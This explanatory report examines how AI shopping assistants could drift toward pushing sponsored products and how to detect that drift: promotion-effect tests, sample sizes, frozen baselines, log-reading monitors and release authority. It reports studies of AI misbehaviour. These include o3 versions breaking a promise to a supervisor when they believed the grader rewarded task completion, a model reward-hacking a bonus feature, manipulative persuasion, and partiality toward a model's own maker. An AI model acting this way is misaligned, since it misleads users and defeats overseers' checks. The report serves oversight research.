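The bias was stronger on subjective questions, such as writing tasks, than on mathematics, and advice about what to buy is often subjective. The bias score fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the student learned through DPO from the large models' choices between answers, instead of imitating answers they wrote.

The judges weren't knowingly favoring their students, since they did little better than chance, and often worse, when asked to identify their students' answers. But the answers carried recognizable traces, because a small classifier could tell which of the three students wrote an answer 82.4% of the time. In a later test, having another model rewrite the answers to remove their style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%.

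The score was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama. Perhaps neither favored its own student, but two judges with the same preferences would also score near zero, because the score measures only their disagreement. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

The high scores for descended models suggest that keeping sales records out of the judge's own training may not be enough. If a company built its judge from the model that writes its ads, or trained it on that model's text, the judge might inherit a preference for sales language. Li and colleagues measured preferences that spread through ordinary answers rather than ads, so applying their results to ads is an extrapolation. The possibility is still a good reason to check which models and data a judge descends from, and to use at least one held-out judge from another developer.

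Telling the judge to avoid this bias didn't help. On comparisons that people had already labeled, a base judge's errors favored its related models by 17.8 on Li and colleagues' scale, where 0 means no favoritism. With a written instruction, the figure was 18.3. Adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3.

### Can a model work out what its grader wants?

Training pushes an assistant towards whatever scores well, but a more capable model might also form beliefs about its grader and act on them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

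The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents said that the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. None of the documents described how a model behaves. In the test, each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish a coding task.

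| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader wanted the task done | Broke its promise when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The test didn't mention the grader's preferences, so the late version was acting on what it had learned from the documents. The same happened with trivial matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. During training, o3 increasingly sided with the grader against users, the company's leadership and an invented EU law. Its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less.

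So leaving the commercial aim out of the assistant's instructions would not reliably keep it hidden. A model can learn from ordinary news that its developer earns money from ads. It can also infer one party's wishes from another's. Højmark and colleagues trained a different model to please OpenAI's leadership, and when its documents described EU law as favoring a certain coding style, the model concluded that the leadership did too. A model could similarly infer that a company with advertisers wants sales, and that its grader probably wants them too.

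Keeping sales out of the reward is a better protection than hiding the sales motive from the model. If sales count towards the reward, hiding the motive achieves little, because training strengthens whatever sells whether or not the model knows why. If sales don't count, a model that wrongly guesses that they are rewarded will earn less by acting on the guess, and further training should usually correct it.

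Even then, an assistant could pass by being honest only when it expects a judge to reward honesty. The late version of o3 mostly kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. An assistant like that could satisfy every outcome-blind judge and still start selling when a shop's instructions mention that the shop tracks conversions.

A company could adapt the experiment to look for the problem. It would train one copy of its assistant on documents saying that graders reward sales and another on documents saying they reward good advice, then compare how often each recommends the P200. A large difference would be a clear warning, but a small one would be harder to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to refine their documents extensively to get reliable results, and the models didn't always recall the new beliefs in complex tasks. Their evidence that siding with the grader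 increases during training also comes from a single run of one model, tested mostly on short coding problems.

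## Would monitoring detect a model becoming more persuasive?

An assistant can pass every accuracy check and still get a little better at selling with each release. Sales figures can't show whether it is steering customers more or giving them better advice, so a company has to measure the steering directly.

### Measuring steering

The most direct test draws lots to decide which product is sponsored, tells the model the result and counts what users choose. Suppose users are choosing between the P200 and the M10. For half of them the model has the P200 as its sponsored printer, and for the other half the M10. The *promotion effect* is the share who choose the P200 when it is sponsored minus the share who choose it when the M10 is. Here are some invented results:

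| Version | Choose the P200 when it is sponsored | Choose the P200 when the M10 is sponsored | Promotion effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 36% | 30% | 6 points |
| New, explains ink costs | 26% | 20% | 6 points |
| New, explains ink costs but pushes the sponsor | 34% | 20% | 14 points |

The draw doesn't depend on the printers' quality or the users' needs, so these are the same on average in both groups, and only the sponsorship can explain a consistent difference. Better advice about ink lowers both percentages and leaves the effect at 6 points. The version in the last row sells fewer P200s than the old one (27% on average, down from 33%), which would look reassuring in a sales report, but the promotion effect has more than doubled.

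A second measure, the *wording gap*, can be measured without users. A tester sends the same question and product facts twice, changing only which product is sponsored, and compares the descriptions. Salvi and colleagues measured something similar in their bookshop experiment by comparing sponsored and other books within each conversation. When told to persuade, the models used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books. They used flat descriptions 42 points less often and caveats 55 points less often.

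When told to hide the persuasion, the models nearly closed the gap in flat descriptions, which fell to 8 points, but the gap in caveats was still 38 points. A monitor that tracked only flat descriptions would have shown a large improvement while the models still steered many readers. Together, the wording features statistically accounted for over 90% of the difference in choices between open and hidden persuasion. The wording gap is therefore a promising early sign, provided the monitor tracks several features.

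The *omission rate* is the share of answers that leave out a drawback from a fixed list, such as the cost of ink. It is most informative when calculated separately for each sponsor. If the model omits the cost of ink in 10% of answers when the M10 is sponsored and 30% when the P200 is, accidental omission can't explain the difference.

These tests work only if the model has access to the sponsor's identity. In a design like ChatGPT's, the model that writes the answers shouldn't have it. But if sales data influenced that model, it might still push people to buy something, or favor brands that sold well in its training logs. To test whether a new version pushes people to buy more, a company can randomly assign users to the old or new version, then compare how many buy anything and how accurately they estimate what it will cost them. To test for brand favoritism, it can swap the names of two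 printers, keep their specifications the same, and see whether the recommendation changes. A good reputation may justify some difference between brands, so the warning sign is a difference that grows.

### How many users does a test need?

Suppose one product in five is sponsored at random, as in the bookshop experiment. With the old version, 22% of users choose a sponsored product, and with the new version, 24% do. The number of users needed per version is roughly

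n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. This gives 7.84 × 0.354 / 0.0004, or about 6,900 users per version. Salvi and colleagues recruited about 400 people per condition because they were looking for differences of around 10 points. At the $2 they paid each participant, before bonuses, testing two versions on 6,900 people each would cost about $28,000, which is little for a large AI company.

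Detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as many users. A rise from 22% to 22.5% takes nearly 110,000 users per version to detect.

Comparing each version only with the one before it can miss slow drift. Suppose the share rises by half a point with every release, from 22% to 27% over ten releases, and the company raises an alarm if a new version measures at least 2 points above the previous one. With 6,900 users per version, the chance of an alarm is about 2% at any one release and below 20% across all ten.

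If the company instead compares each release with a frozen copy of the original, the same 2-point alarm has a 50% chance of going off at the fourth release and about a 92% chance at the sixth. By the tenth, the alarm is almost certain to go off.

The company has to keep the frozen model running and randomly assign users to either it or the new model. Old results aren't a substitute, because shoppers may have grown warier of chatbots since then, or the catalog may have changed. The company also has to keep the same baseline, because a comparison with a more recent model would miss any drift that occurred before that model.

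### What a known bonus does during training

A company could catch drift earlier by looking for it during training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces CHERRL, a training setup with a deliberate flaw in the reward:

reward = clean judge's score + α × bonus

The bonus is 1 if an answer contains a chosen feature, such as a particular phrase, and 0 otherwise. The reward therefore has the same form as quality + λ × conversion. The researchers recorded quality and the bonus separately, so they could see when a model began getting the bonus instead of improving its answers.

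The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, either to follow detailed instructions or to answer medical questions. Each run rewarded one of four features, with α set to 0.5. They defined the start of reward hacking as the step by which the bonus had raised the average reward noticeably above the clean score and the feature had become common among top-scoring answers. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

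The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs:

| Rewarded feature | Task | Onset (training step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm closing phrases | Medical | 68 | 1.02 |
| Certain words | Medical | 91 | 0.91 |
| Certain words | Instructions | 116 | 1.09 |
| Three-part format | Instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 0.53 |

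The odds ratio comes from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It is the odds that a good answer contains the feature divided by the odds that a poor one does, so a ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both.

The researchers conclude that models exploit a feature soonest when it already tends to appear in good answers, but the figures support a slightly weaker claim. The features that models began exploiting early were about equally common in good and poor answers, while self-praise, which was much rarer in good answers, took far longer to spread. The evidence is also limited to one run per row.

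For a shopping assistant, this suggests that confident and enthusiastic language would spread early. Good answers often sound confident, and "the M10 is the right printer for you" could come from an honest adviser or a pushy one. False claims lower a competent judge's score, so they would probably appear later, if at all. A company that checked only for false claims might therefore miss the early change in tone.

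Once hacking began, it usually spread fast. In five of the six runs, use of the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was the three-part format, which the untrained model could produce on request only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Any current model can easily write enthusiastically, so difficulty is unlikely to slow the spread of enthusiasm.

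The researchers also varied the size of the bonus in two of the runs:

| Bonus (α) | Onset, certain words (medical) | Onset, three-part format (instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 133 | 316 |
| 0.5 | 91 | 301 |
| 1.0 | 70 | 262 |

A smaller bonus delayed the hacking but didn't prevent it. At every bonus size, use of the format took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%.

A small weight on conversion might likewise only delay drift, though even the smallest bonus in CHERRL is large by comparison. In the last printer example, the sales pitch raised conversion by 0.15, so at λ = 1 it would gain half as much as the smallest bonus. CHERRL also gave the bonus every time the feature appeared, while only one pitch in five led to a sale. Real drift might therefore be slower than in CHERRL, which would make it harder to notice.

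### Could an agent find the drift in the logs?

The damage was visible on tests close to the training task. On a separate test of following instructions, the model trained without a bonus scored 33.3, and those trained with one scored between 23.7 and 27.3. But on Arena-Hard, a general test that a model judge grades, the self-praising model scored higher than the one trained without a bonus, 10.5 to 8.5. The researchers suspect that the judge gave higher scores to some of the same habits that the bonus had rewarded. A company that relied on general benchmarks could have mistaken the worse model for an improvement.

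They also built an agent that looks for hacking in the training log. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not to how much of each score came from the bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what has changed, counts how often the suspicious feature appears, and narrows down when that count started rising rapidly. Like the self-internalization gap, it needs no held-out judge.

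The best version found the hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of the onset was off by 20 steps on average. Four of its six estimates fell within the range of plausible onsets, and the other two were 5 and 6 steps early. Analyzing each run cost about five cents. General coding agents given the same logs also found hacking in every run but were less accurate about when it began. One based on Claude Haiku placed the onset of medical self-praise at step 158 instead of 460.

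Simpler monitors, which examined 16 evenly spaced steps one at a time, missed the hacking in three of the six runs. A single friendly closing looks harmless, and only a comparison over time shows that nearly every answer now has one. The same is probably true of sales language.

These results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm, because all six test runs contained hacking. The agent also read complete logs after training had finished. The rewarded features left visible traces, such as a repeated phrase, but leaving out a fact about ink would not. A company could give such an agent a list of known drawbacks and have it count how often the assistant mentions them, but CHERRL didn't test that.

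### What do existing persuasion tests measure?

Several published tests measure persuasion, but few involve shopping. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade evaluation, which counts attempts whether or not they succeed. The evaluation instructs a model to argue for one of 600 statements, ranging from harmless facts to incitement to violence, with a simulated person who disagrees. An evaluator model then decides whether each reply tries to persuade. Many leading models often argued for harmful positions.

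Counting attempts to persuade takes few resources and puts nobody at risk. But to detect persuasion drift, a tester would have to remove the instruction to persuade. The tester could ask ordinary shopping questions and count the replies that argue for a product the user hadn't asked about. A yes-or-no label would stop being useful once a model argued for something in nearly every reply, because it doesn't measure how strong the arguments are.

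Google DeepMind has also measured success. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. Others talked to a model with the same kind of goal but instructions not to deceive. A control group read one-sided information cards.

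In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative tactic when the model had instructions to use such tactics, and 8.8% did when it had no such instructions. Yet the two versions were about equally good at changing people's minds about policies, and both changed minds more effectively than the cards did. A monitor that counted manipulative phrases would have recorded a large difference between two versions with similar effects.

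The supplement task is the closest to shopping. The openly manipulative version changed more people's preferences than the cards did, but the number who gave up part of their bonus for a trial of the product did not differ significantly. So a change in stated preference is weak evidence of a change in purchases. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company would have to test in each of its main markets.

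Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a different kind of test, which scores how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. A variant with reduced safety training did better than Claude Opus 5 had on the same kind of test, and slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1. The test measures how well the model could help a propagandist, which may have little to do with how it recommends products such as printers.

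Current models can almost certainly persuade people. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) summarizes dozens of the institute's experiments, with over 80,000 participants, and concludes that AI can outperform human experts in short text conversations. But Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that this power has not shown up outside experiments. The objection is weaker for shopping assistants than for election campaigns, because someone who asks which printer to buy is already paying attention to the model and is about to decide.

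### Judges that change their minds

Running a wording test on thousands of answers requires a model judge, and *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to be careful with one. The benchmark tests ad placement, not persuasion. It keeps the answer and the ad the same but moves the ad to one of four positions. People then say which version they prefer, which ad they would be more likely to click and which seems less manipulative.

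Eight leading models judged the same pairs. When the researchers swapped the order of the two versions, the models' verdicts were inconsistent in 31% of cases on average, and in 24% for the most consistent model. The best model matched the human answer, which could be either version or a tie, only about half the time.

A company that uses a model to judge which of two answers is pushier should run every comparison with the answers in both orders and check a sample against human judgments. It should also use the same judge model for every release, or regrade the old answers whenever it changes judges. Otherwise, a difference between judges could be mistaken for drift in the assistant, or could hide real drift.

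In the human results, people preferred the ad late in the answer when it had no label and after the answer when it had one. A company that followed user preference without labeling its ads would therefore end up moving them into the advice.

### What can outsiders measure?

Outside researchers can test whether a model favors the company that built it, even though they can't randomly assign which company builds a model. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven AI companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Judge models scored how favorable each reply was to the company in the story.

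Suppose a company's models score 0.50 for favorability on stories about their own maker and 0.40 on stories about others. Their maker's scandals may simply have been milder. If other companies' models score 0.44 and 0.40 on the same two sets of stories, milder scandals explain 0.04 of the difference, and the remaining 0.06 is *partiality*. Finke and Casper's statistical model makes the same kind of comparison and also adjusts for the judge and the wording of the question.

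| Company | Partiality (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba, Meta, Google | No significant effect |

The method would suit a shop's assistant well, since an auditor could compare how favorably the assistant describes the shop's own brand with how favorably other companies' assistants describe the same products. The news study needed only paid access to the models and detected biases that no single conversation would have revealed.

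The newest model was the least partial at each of the four companies whose models showed an effect. The newest models may be fairer, or they may be better at recognizing tests. At least 23 replies from two Claude models included a suspicion that the user was testing the model, for example with a fabricated article. Results from a developer interface may also not apply to the app people shop with, which may use different instructions or even a different version of the model.

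Outsiders also have trouble observing purchases. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) points out that a recommendation in a transcript is not evidence of a purchase. Auditors could pay volunteers to shop with the real app and report what they bought, but recruiting 6,900 people per version would be expensive.

Automated tests are cheaper and can be larger than they usually are. Maier and colleagues ran 100 trials per model in each experiment, which gives a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points. That is enough to show that a model often promotes sponsors, but not to track small changes between releases. Detecting a rise from 47% to 52% would take about 1,600 trials of each release.

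Auditors also need a fixed baseline of their own, because companies retire old models. They could put the same private set of shopping questions to every release and save the answers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* already runs each new release on benchmarks for other risks, which are kept private so that they stay out of training data. Auditors could later compare the saved answers for wording and omissions, and ask new volunteers which printer they would choose after reading them, but nobody could continue the old conversations.

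### What can regulators demand?

Existing rules cover parts of the problem. The EU's Digital Markets Act, cited by Finke and Casper, bars the largest platforms from ranking their own products more favorably than similar ones from other companies. A partiality test could provide evidence of a violation. It would help less against a platform that favored whichever outside seller brought in the most revenue.

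Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable people, but Akbulut and colleagues note that the ban applies only where these cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Slow persuasion drift might never meet that standard for any one person. If 10 million people ask which printer to buy and a 2-point drift leads 200,000 more of them to buy the P200, each of those buyers loses only $70 over three years, but together they lose $14 million. Akbulut and colleagues also point out that small harms to individuals can add up to a large one for society.

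Salvi and colleagues suggest independent audits of models' instructions and behavior, or explicit limits on the persuasive techniques that shopping agents may use. Limits on techniques would be hard to enforce, because the models in their experiment easily changed tactics when told to be subtle. A regulator with the power to inspect records could instead ask for the frozen model, the results of every comparison with it, and the figures that managers saw when they chose a release, none of which outsiders have. If the regulator didn't ask for every comparison, a company that ran five tests could publish only the most flattering one.

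### Who can stop a release?

If a developer uses a monitor's score as a reward, or keeps adjusting a model until the score looks good, the score can become less informative. The monitor is therefore mainly useful for deciding whether to release the model, and someone must have the authority to block the release.

That person should not have targets for revenue or daily users, and must be able to refuse a model even if its A/B test results are good, as they were for the sycophantic version of ChatGPT. If senior managers can overrule a refusal, they should at least have to record their reasons where an auditor can read them.

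The rule for stopping a release matters as much as who applies it. If a company stops a release only when a test finds a statistically significant rise, it can make a stop less likely by testing fewer people. A test with 400 users per version would detect a real rise from 22% to 24% only about 10% of the time, compared with 80% for a test with 6,900 users per version.

A better rule lets the company launch a new version only after showing that the whole 95% confidence interval for the change from the frozen model lies below 2 points. With 400 users per version and no real change, the interval typically extends to almost 6 points, so the test is too small to justify a launch. With 6,900 users per version, it extends to about 1.4 points, and a version with no real change passes about four times in five. A company that wants better odds has to test more people, and it should fix the number in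 advance so that it can't repeat the test until the model passes.
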